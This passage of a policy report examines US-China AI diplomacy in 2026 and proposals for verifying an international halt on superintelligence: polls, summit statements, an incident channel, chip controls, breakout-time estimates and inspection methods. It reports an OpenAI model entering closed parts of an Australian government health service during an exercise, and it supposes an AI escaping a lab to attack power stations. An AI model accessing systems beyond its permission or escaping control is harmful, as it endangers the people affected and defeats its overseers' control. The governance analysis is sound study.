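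The researchers also disagreed about the pace of AI progress. About 35% said a slower rate over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 27% chose the current rate and 38% a faster one. Many evidently wanted AI to advance quickly despite giving extinction a serious chance. Their views may have changed since they answered in late 2023, because AI has become far more capable. However, the 2016 and 2022 surveys in the same series also found a median probability of 5% for extremely bad outcomes, so researchers' concern was substantial but not clearly rising, at least up to 2023.

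The public is more cautious. The Future of Life Institute asked Americans about superhuman AI in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Gallup asked Americans to choose between safety rules and speed in *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), a survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological leadership. YouGov asked British adults about a ban for the campaign group ControlAI. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) covers how Americans feel about AI in daily life.

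| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Future of Life Institute** | 2,000 Americans | When, if ever, to develop superhuman AI | 64% said never, or not until proven safe and controllable |
| **Gallup** | 3,128 Americans | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| **YouGov** | 2,344 British adults | Whether to ban AI smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
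| **Pew** | 5,023 Americans | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |

Two of the sponsors campaign for restrictions, but Gallup's result points the same way. Pew's polling shows that concern about AI has grown since 2021, when only 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited. That worry may be about jobs or fake videos as much as about extinction.

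None of these questions covered what a government should do if its rival kept developing advanced AI. In the Gallup survey, about four in five Americans also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many must therefore want both safety rules and a lead. Respondents didn't have to choose between the two, so a president could cite the survey to support either a treaty or a race.

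Chinese opinion is harder to gauge. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* includes Ipsos polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos's Chinese sample is more urban, educated and prosperous than the country as a whole, and people can like today's AI products but fear superintelligence. Even so, Chinese leaders probably face less public pressure to slow down than American leaders do.

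### What leaders say

Xi Jinping and Trump both spoke about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that Xi also told the wider summit that the digital economy and AI were engines of growth. He urged members to use AI to upgrade their industries, so his call for human control was not a call for slower development.

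Trump told the same gathering that AI was almost completely good but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" or anything else that would stifle the technology, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

Trump may have been rejecting only global rules on AI, not all regulation. Turkey's state news agency reported his phrase as "globalist regulation", in Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). That would fit what Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September, when he rejected any "globalist scheme of control". A president who opposes only global rules might still accept national ones, or a bargain with China alone. Either position rules out the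 kind of international authority that many treaty proposals rely on.

Trump's other remarks that autumn don't settle the matter. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early November he told reporters he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. The condition about China is the most consistent part of his position. Someone with that view might accept limits that bound both countries equally, but would need to believe that China was complying.

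Other governments have gone further in their public statements. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), his office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

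This is a change for Britain, which joined the United States in refusing to sign an AI declaration at a Paris summit in February 2025. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) reports that sixty-one countries and blocs signed it. None of the compact's four subjects is a limit on how capable AI may become, so it would not be a restraint agreement. Burnham also wants international principles to come before a British AI law, so British companies face no new restrictions in the meantime. The G20 may be a difficult place to start because the American government has asked the group not to govern AI.

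European leaders talk about control too, but much of their effort goes into catching up. Xinhua's report on their November meeting in Dublin, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026), describes plans for seven large computing centres costing about €30 billion. Even if these centres never train a frontier model, they would add to the places an agreement might have to cover.

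### An alert channel without an alarm level

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and planned a fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The most concrete result for AI came in Washington in September, when the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people had compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone".

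A channel like this could prevent a misunderstanding. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and broke into Chinese power stations, Chinese commanders might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack, and a quick warning could stop them from retaliating. The channel might also let one government ask the other for help in shutting the system down.

The White House document announcing the US-China incident channel does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that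 without shared criteria for alerts, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian government health statistics service that were closed to the public. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Depending on the definition, this might count as a serious incident, because the model had no permission to enter, or as a minor one, because it did little harm. Either way, a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia.

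A government that honestly reports losing control of a system also reveals how advanced its AI is and invites demands to stop. It has the strongest reason to stay silent about the accidents its rival would most want to know about. The reporting channel therefore works best for incidents that the other side is likely to notice anyway.

In a speech on 10 November, before that month's summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American preparations, said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews staff, 2026). Testing methods might be a useful starting point, since each side could share them without handing over its models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites,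 thought cooperation could start with limited technical exchanges of this kind but that distrust might hold it back.

The two governments' public accounts of the talks differ in several places:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the forum** | Super Intelligence Dialogue, a term the White House says both leaders chose | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
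| **Agenda for November** | Testing before release, human authority over important decisions, incident alerts | Another exchange, with none of these listed |
| **Result in Shenzhen** | Humans stay involved in major military actions | Both should cooperate on safety and keep AI under human control |

In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026), Liu compares the two governments' summaries of the May summit and finds that both promised stability but meant different things by it. Such ambiguity helps leaders announce success, but it is a poor basis for a restraint agreement, in which each side has to know exactly what the other has promised.

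Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's gives a threshold for alerts or a date for the channel to open. Trump and Xi did agree to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", which could include AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Much seems to depend on the two men, but a ban on superintelligence would have to last after both have left office.

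### Humans and weapons

Bessent is the main source for the understanding on military AI, which he described on American television the day after the summit. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him in full. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence he narrowed this to "major military actions", and later to launching a "major military operation".

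These versions would permit very different things. A swarm of drones that chose its own targets would break the first rule, but might satisfy the last if a general had approved the operation. "Involved" could mean that a person approves each strike, that someone watches a screen and can intervene, or that an officer once wrote the system's instructions. Bessent did not mention inspections, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks count as major.

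The Chinese account includes only the general phrase about human control. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden had made a narrower promise that humans would keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included that promise in their summaries, which makes it better evidence of a shared position than Bessent's statement.

Even a precise rule on military decisions would not address most of the danger from superintelligence. A company could build an uncontrollable system that no military uses, and a government could keep humans in charge of its missiles while letting AI run its AI research.

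Two days after the summit, a larger group of governments agreed at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva to start drawing up international rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The agreement followed 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write a text, but governments left open whether it will be legally binding (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

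Countries kept developing autonomous weapons during the thirteen years it took to reach the start of a negotiation. The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes and wants it to begin operating by October 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). If the Pentagon meets that deadline and the experts use all of their two years, the command will be operating more than a year before governments have a text to vote on.

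### Chips, copying and the gap between rivals

Governments lose money and goodwill through their AI chip policies, so these policies are better evidence of their priorities than summit speeches. Bessent confirmed in November that the H200, which he described as Nvidia's second tier of AI chip, was still the best that Chinese buyers could get under licence. That same week, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting better chips abroad. It would require American licences for advanced AI chips going to data centre customers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, even though none of these countries had joined the race to superintelligence.

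Export controls have not stopped chip smuggling. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang had resigned earlier in November, but Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). Huang said that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. Nobody at the hearing established how many chips had reached China.

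American officials also complain about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that, by the Beijing summit in May, Kratsios had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI. In September, three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

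Chinese officials replied in talks in July that distillation was a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere do use it, and it is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. The size of its effect is also disputed. One American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

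If the official is right, copying would let Chinese companies stay close behind American ones for as long as the American companies advance. But if American companies stopped, Chinese companies would soon run out of better models to copy, and overtaking might be much harder than catching up. The fear that China would race ahead during an American pause would then be partly mistaken. That fear is better founded if Chinese companies develop their models mostly on their own.

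Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI depend on what one measures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In late 2026 the strongest public models were still American, with the best Chinese ones some months behind. Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind" in chip-making.

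These comparisons cover only models that companies have released. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, which Axios published in November 2026, reports that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. The American lead may therefore be longer than released models suggest, unless Chinese companies are also holding back models. A lead of a few months would be too short for a state that needed a year to make its AI safe, but it would be long if AI could soon do a decade's research in that time.

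### Whom each side expects to defect

In the American account, China is the likely defector. Its companies have copied American models without permission and obtained chips despite the controls. Bessent said people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and called an American lead the best defence against them. On this view, a government that tolerates evasion of existing rules would probably tolerate evasion of a future treaty too, so the United States should not slow down just because China promises to.

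The Chinese government describes the same rivalry as an attempt to hold other countries back. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, technological monopolies, and "unilateral coercive measures", which in practice means American export controls. It also calls for keeping AI under human control. In September 2026 a journalist asked the foreign ministry whether the new dialogue with Washington, limited to safety and alerts, meant China was giving up its broader, multilateral approach. Spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking with the United States. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency, reports the exchange.

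The United States can easily look to Beijing like the country that would refuse to be bound by a global agreement. Its companies are closest to superintelligence, its government declined to sign the Paris declaration, and Kratsios told the UN Security Council in 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. A Chinese official might reasonably ask why China should restrain itself when the leading country says publicly that it won't.

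Each account also serves the interests of the government that gives it. Rules that slow everyone's development set the leader back more than a follower. China gives up little by supporting the United Nations while it is behind, so that support is weak evidence of restraint. American warnings about theft justify controls that would help American companies even if nobody feared a catastrophe. No restraint agreement exists, so neither government is accusing the other of breaking one. Distillation may violate a company's terms of service, and export controls may be unfriendly, but a state could do either and still keep a promise not to build superintelligence.

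The quarrels matter because each side uses them to predict what the other would do under an agreement. Under the theory of Roussel and colleagues, the leading country should show more restraint than the one behind, because it has less to gain by hurrying. Their public positions are closer to the reverse. American leaders may not think their lead is large enough to win carefully, or they may not think the danger is great.

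American and Chinese scientists trust each other more than their governments do. China Focus describes twelve rounds of dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, which produced a shared glossary of AI terms. It also describes a 2024 meeting in Beijing where researchers from both countries agreed on five "red lines", including one against AI copying itself without human approval. These contacts continued after official cooperation on AI had mostly broken down. However, China Focus acknowledges that their results rarely reach policymakers, and that Chinese institutes' ties to the state make some Western researchers wary.

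### Is the fear strong enough?

Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived risk is rising and could make a moratorium serve a state's own interest. Events in 2026 offer some support for this. Ten days before Xi's September visit to the White House, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda. Trump and Xi then agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel, apparently persuaded to talk by fear of those risks.

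Whether it would persuade them to stop depends on numbers that no poll has measured. Take two equal rivals in Roussel and colleagues' model, with the winner taking everything. If both pause, each can expect 0.5. A state that races alone wins about 82% of the time, and gets 1 for a safe win or loses C in a catastrophe. If its leader believes that racing carries a risk p, it can expect 0.82(1 − p − pC). Pausing is better when C is above roughly 0.39/p − 1:

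| Risk the leader believes in | Loss of control must be at least this many times as bad as winning is good |
|---|---|
| **15%** | 1.6 |
| **5%** | 6.8 |
| **1%** | 38 |
| **0.1%** | about 390 |

This version keeps the speed gained by racing fixed, whereas in the original model a safer race also gives less of an advantage. The decision depends heavily on one person's belief about the risk. Suppose a president thinks losing control would be 20 times as bad as winning would be good. If he accepts the median researcher's risk estimate of 5%, he should pause if he is at least 17% sure that his rival will. If he thinks the risk is 1%, he should race whatever his rival does.

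A president who calls the danger a hoax presumably puts its probability well below 5%, whatever researchers and voters think. Xi's private estimate is unknown, and his public statements are consistent with either fearing extinction or wanting a respectable reason to constrain the United States. Leaders may also weigh things the model leaves out, such as the next election, the stock market or their place in history.

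Opinion can still influence governments indirectly. Voters who want safety rules can make a pause less politically risky, and scientists can change a leader's judgment, as they did over atomic weapons. But Gallup's respondents also wanted to stay ahead of other countries, and a leader who shares that wish will look for measures that offer some safety without giving up the lead. The dialogue, the alert channel and the promise about military decisions are all measures of this kind, since none of them requires either country to train a smaller model or delay one.

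## Studies of whether a breach could be detected and stopped

No measure that the United States and China had agreed on by December 2026 depended on inspectors. A restraint agreement would depend on them, because neither country is likely to hold back for long if it can't tell whether the other is doing the same. Researchers have therefore studied how states could find a hidden AI project and whether they could stop it before it finished.

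### The time available

An agreement can stop a defector only if the other states respond within the breakout time:

time to notice + time to confirm + time to stop < breakout time

If training a superintelligence takes 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, a state secretly training one on 100,000 H100s would need 117 days at the speed Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. Nobody knows how many operations are really needed, but two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would ban training above 10²⁷.

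Under the draft, an accused state has five days to explain itself and must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a formal demand. If confirming the breach takes ten days in all and stopping it takes another 30, the other states must notice it within 77 days to stop it by day 117. If a whistleblower comes forward on day 60, the other states stop the project on day 100, with 17 days to spare, but if the whistleblower waits until day 90, they stop it 13 days too late.

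The count starts when training starts, but other states might have earlier warning because building a data centre of this size takes much longer and is hard to miss. They would have less time if the defector started from a stolen model, or if the system became dangerous before its training ended.

A smaller hidden cluster is harder to find but also slower. The table uses the same assumptions, and 10²⁴ operations is the draft's own limit on training:

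| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations | Main ways to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | 3 hours | 117 days | Satellites, electricity use, public records |
| **10,000** | 28 hours | 3.2 years | Satellites, backed by other evidence |
| **1,000** | 12 days | 32 years | Sales records, inspections, informants |
| **100** | 117 days | 320 years | The same, with less confidence |
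| **16** | 2 years | 2,000 years | The same, with less confidence still |

A cluster small enough for satellites to miss would need years to complete dangerous training if that takes 10²⁷ operations, but if 10²⁴ is enough, 1,000 chips could finish before anyone had confirmed a suspicion.

### What the draft treaty would limit

Nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous AI, so Scher and colleagues choose a cautious limit. They set it below the level at which they expect danger with 2025 algorithms, leaving some room for better ones. Article IV of the draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and further training of an existing model above 10²³. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must submit its code and data, use only approved methods and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs are unrestricted. The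 Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the draft would forbid anyone to repeat a training run that was already public in 2025. The drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, whereas inspectors can count operations.

Article V would require each member, within 120 days, to place every cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a facility that it has declared to the other members. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Clusters below the limit could do little harm, because 16 H100s would need a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Any larger undeclared cluster would be a breach in itself, so inspectors would not have to prove what it was for.

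Under Article VI, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could trade chips fairly freely, but sales of chip-making machines would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a state might otherwise join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

Article VII lets inspectors check what the declared chips are doing, and requires owners to switch off any chips the inspectors can't check. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Connecting the chips with slow cables could therefore prevent large training runs while still letting people use existing AI.

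Articles VIII and IX restrict research because better methods could make small clusters dangerous. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Governments could interview these people, track where they work and place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising ways to check such limits, including some for finding covert projects. The drafters concede that a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary computers could be very hard to detect, which makes the research restrictions the weakest part of their scheme.

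Article X, which covers suspected breaches, offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families and forbids members to interfere with each other's satellites and similar means of observation. It allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, but each needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could have used its veto to shield itself from punishment over atomic weapons. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and on what it could infer from the refusal.

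### Leavers, outsiders and force

Article XV requires a member to give a year's notice before leaving, and to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. A government in a hurry to build superintelligence would probably do neither. The drafters acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they suggest stronger precautions. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working, or members could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them.

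States that never join are a problem even if they have no AI programme. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, expects members to worry that researchers will move to such states or that another member will secretly conduct research there. Monitoring outsiders also costs money, which may discourage small countries from joining. The team would offer new members access to supervised computing power and help with the costs. Outsiders would get no chips, and members could refuse to import their AI services. Members would also forbid their citizens and companies to assist banned research anywhere. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out and become obsolete.

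If these measures fail, Article XII lets members take "Protective Actions". Except in an emergency, they must first try trade restrictions, limits on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Members could then sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them in a military strike. An attacker would have to explain publicly what it was doing and what would make it stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate.

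A single member may act on what it considers credible evidence, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. This avoids the deadlock of the Security Council, but it makes enforcement subject to the unilateralist's curse. If twenty members each judge the same ambiguous evidence, the most alarmed member determines whether an attack takes place.

### A coalition against a common threat

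The draft borrows many of its methods from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but its authors think non-proliferation is a poor model for the agreement as a whole. *The Coalition* (2025), an essay by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, instead compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition, in which rivals join forces against an urgent threat. Athens and Sparta did so against Persia, as did Britain and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, and Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan.

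One reason for the preference is that the models have different aims. Non-proliferation lets the current owners of a technology keep it while denying it to terrorists and unreliable states. The MIRI draft would stop everyone, including the superpowers, from creating superintelligence or doing the research that leads to it. A defector would then have to hide years of research as well as the final training run.

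Another reason is that the team does not expect deterrence to be enough. It imagines that some powerful people and companies would want the prize so much that no threat would deter them, so the others would have to make success impossible. A coalition also commits its members to spend heavily. At its peak, the Second World War took more than 40% of the United States' annual output, and the team expects a halt to AI to cost much less. Finally, coalitions are temporary. The members would use the halt to solve the problems that made it necessary, whereas non-proliferation tends to preserve the existing order.

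The essay concedes that superintelligence is not a clear or external enemy like an invading army, and that people may doubt whether anyone can defeat it. This is a serious weakness in the comparison. Neither Churchill nor Stalin had to worry that the other would secretly create a second Nazi Germany. The essay also imagines that one of the two leading powers is fairly confident superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has only enough doubt to hesitate. In several of the models of two rival states, such a difference was enough to start a race. The examples do show that bitter rivals can cooperate quickly once both are frightened, which is the condition the draft depends on.

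### Why chips are the main point of control

Ideas and software are easy to copy, but advanced AI chips depend on very few companies. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make around 90% of the most advanced processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the specialized memory that AI chips need. If these companies' home governments cooperated, they could track new chips from the time they are made or halt production.

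Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under control, and finding hidden ones. They think governments could do the first two even if small clusters became dangerous, because they could track and monitor each chip. But they expect enforcement to fail at finding hidden chips.

Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest secret cluster. Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one small test, a computer program recognised every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts, about as much as 10,000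 H100s, and missed all four that used less. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but a state might still be able to hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Smuggling already makes it harder to control the supply of chips. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for the 117-day project in the example if someone brought them together. Smuggling would be less dangerous if China joined an agreement, since China would have to search for the chips itself, but American officials would want proof that it had found them.

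Domestic chip production is a slower threat. China is trying to reproduce each step of the supply chain, and the MIRI team says progress has been slow because the technology is complex. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a secret factory for the most advanced chips is infeasible today. If simpler chips became sufficient for dangerous AI, secret factories to make them would be easier to build, but they would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres that used their chips.

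A stolen model undermines chip control more directly, because the thief can skip most of the training. The draft's lower limit on further training, 10²³ operations, is meant for models that exist when the agreement begins, but 1,000 H100s could reach it in about 28 hours. The danger also depends on the model's abilities. The drafters warned that if AI could do much of the work of AI research, states would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which would require more intrusive checks. In August 2025 they thought existing models were probably not capable enough to make this necessary. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the leading companies' research, so that assumption looks out of date.

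### Limits that become too generous

Better algorithms are the most general threat, because they reduce the number of chips a defector needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a fixed limit of 10²⁴ operations would, after five years, allow models that would have needed 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations when the agreement began. To keep the same protection, states would have to reduce the largest cluster allowed to go undeclared from 16 H100s to about five after one year, and to less than a single chip after three. Scher and colleagues accept that no tolerable system of inspections could keep working for more than a few years at this rate, because ordinary computers would eventually be enough to train dangerous models.

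If the computing power needed falls by a factor of three, the example project on 100,000 chips takes 39 days instead of 117. Confirming and stopping it still takes 40 days, so the other states would be too late even if they noticed it on the first day.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance by a factof about seven, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. States might get no warning of another such discovery, especially if a defector made it in secret.

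The average rate could rise too. Scher and colleagues warn that AI able to automate much of AI development could find more efficient algorithms faster, which would make up for limits on hardware. If the computing power needed fell by a factor of ten each year, the 117-day project would take 12 days after one year and about a day after two.

The draft's research ban is supposed to prevent this, so the limits on chips depend on the part of the agreement that is hardest to check. Scher and colleagues also point out that algorithms will improve before any agreement starts, so models trained at the limit may by then be much more capable than the ones they had in mind. The draft lets its technical body lower the limits for thirty days without waiting for the Executive Council. But each reduction would bring more laboratories and businesses under inspection, and either the United States or China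 could refuse to extend it.

### Which checks are ready

Researchers have proposed many ways to check what chips are doing. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's catalogue, Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) covers methods that range from inspectors, cameras and satellites to mathematical proofs of how a developer trained a model. These methods are at very different stages of development. The International Atomic Energy Agency already operates more than 1,400 cameras and has placed over 23,000 seals on nuclear equipment. Inspectors could do similar work in data centres with little new technology, and governments could start checking sales records and electricity use and conducting interviews at once.

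Checks built into the chips would take longer. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 study by Aarne, Fist and Withers, which estimated that checks able to withstand a competent state secretly trying to cheat would take two to five years to develop. Less secure versions might take only months. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues had seen little progress and thought the estimate still applied. Fitting the checks to existing chips might then take another year or two. Until then, inspectors would have to stay in the data centres, or the owners would have to switch the chips off.

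Some newer methods would reveal less to the inspectors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method in which inspectors record a digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. If they later become suspicious, the owner must show that the declared work matches the fingerprints. This could expose secret work in a declared data centre, but it would not help find an undeclared one.

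### Agreements that help the first defector least

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine how far AI chips themselves could enforce an agreement. Each chip would share a tamper-resistant case with a second processor, which could prove to others what the chip had computed and block forbidden computations.

Rivals would need to trust this second processor. They could design it together, or each could supply its own and have the device shut down whenever the two processors gave different results. Inspectors would also take some finished devices apart. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a manufacturer that had tampered with a thousand devices.

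Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, the chips only report what they do. A state can break the rules at any time, but the others soon find out and can stop complying too. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block any use that breaks the rules, and no state can change the rules alone.

Restricting what chips can do could help a successful cheat more than verification would, even though it sounds safer. A state that found a way around the restrictions would be free to race while its rivals' chips were still restricted, and the rivals might need a long time to remove the restrictions. Verification gives the first defector a smaller head start, but it leaves everyone with unrestricted chips, so a very fast race could follow if the agreement collapsed.

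A simple model shows why the head start matters. A state gets 1 if the agreement continues, W if it wins a race safely, and nothing if it loses or if the race ends in catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is d, and the first defector wins with probability p if there is none. Defection does not pay as long as

W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement (W = 1.5) and d = 10%, the agreement is stable as long as the first defector has less than a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection could keep the defector's chance below that. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the threshold falls to 56%, and a small head start might be enough to tempt a state. If d also rises to 33%, the threshold returns to about 75%.

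The model treats losing to a rival as no better than extinction, which makes defection look riskier than it would to many governments. If losing were worth 0.5, the first threshold would fall from 74% to 61%. The other state in this model responds to a breach by racing too, which takes away the defector's advantage but adds a second dangerous project. That response is therefore useful to a survival consensus only as a threat to discourage a breach, not as a way to stop one.

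### Inspectors and secrets

Some scholars doubt that states would ever accept such inspections. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost the same, and both are spread throughout a country's economy and armed forces. An inspector who examines a country's main AI models might therefore learn about its algorithms, its data and how its forces would fight, whereas one who visits a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks and aircraft.

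The MIRI draft partly avoids the first difficulty because it limits the size of a training run whatever its purpose, so an inspector who finds an undeclared cluster of 5,000 chips does not need to know whether the army or a bank owns it.

Inspections could still expose secrets, because medium-sized training runs would need a review of their code and data, and armies also use large clusters. The draft would allow more automatic monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, although it admits that this might look unfair to other members. It also lists leaked secrets and the loss of America's lead in AI among the plan's drawbacks. The newer checks could reduce what inspectors see, but the most secure of them still need years of work.

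Vaynman and Volpe propose making military uses of AI easier to recognise, rather than trying to control AI itself. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set common standards, such as digital watermarks or separate hardware for military systems. They point out that policy can make military and civilian technology easier to tell apart. American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets looked alike in the 1960s, until planners put the missiles in hardened underground silos and kept the space rockets above ground. Companies might join the cartel because governments are large customers and exclusion would be expensive. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside could have cost them $600 million a year.

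A cartel of this kind might prevent some military misunderstandings, but it would not limit how capable AI becomes. Vaynman and Volpe also say the cartel could work only if cheating gave a state no more than a small, brief advantage, and if the first state to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals. A consensus on surviving advanced AI has to hold even if these conditions fail.

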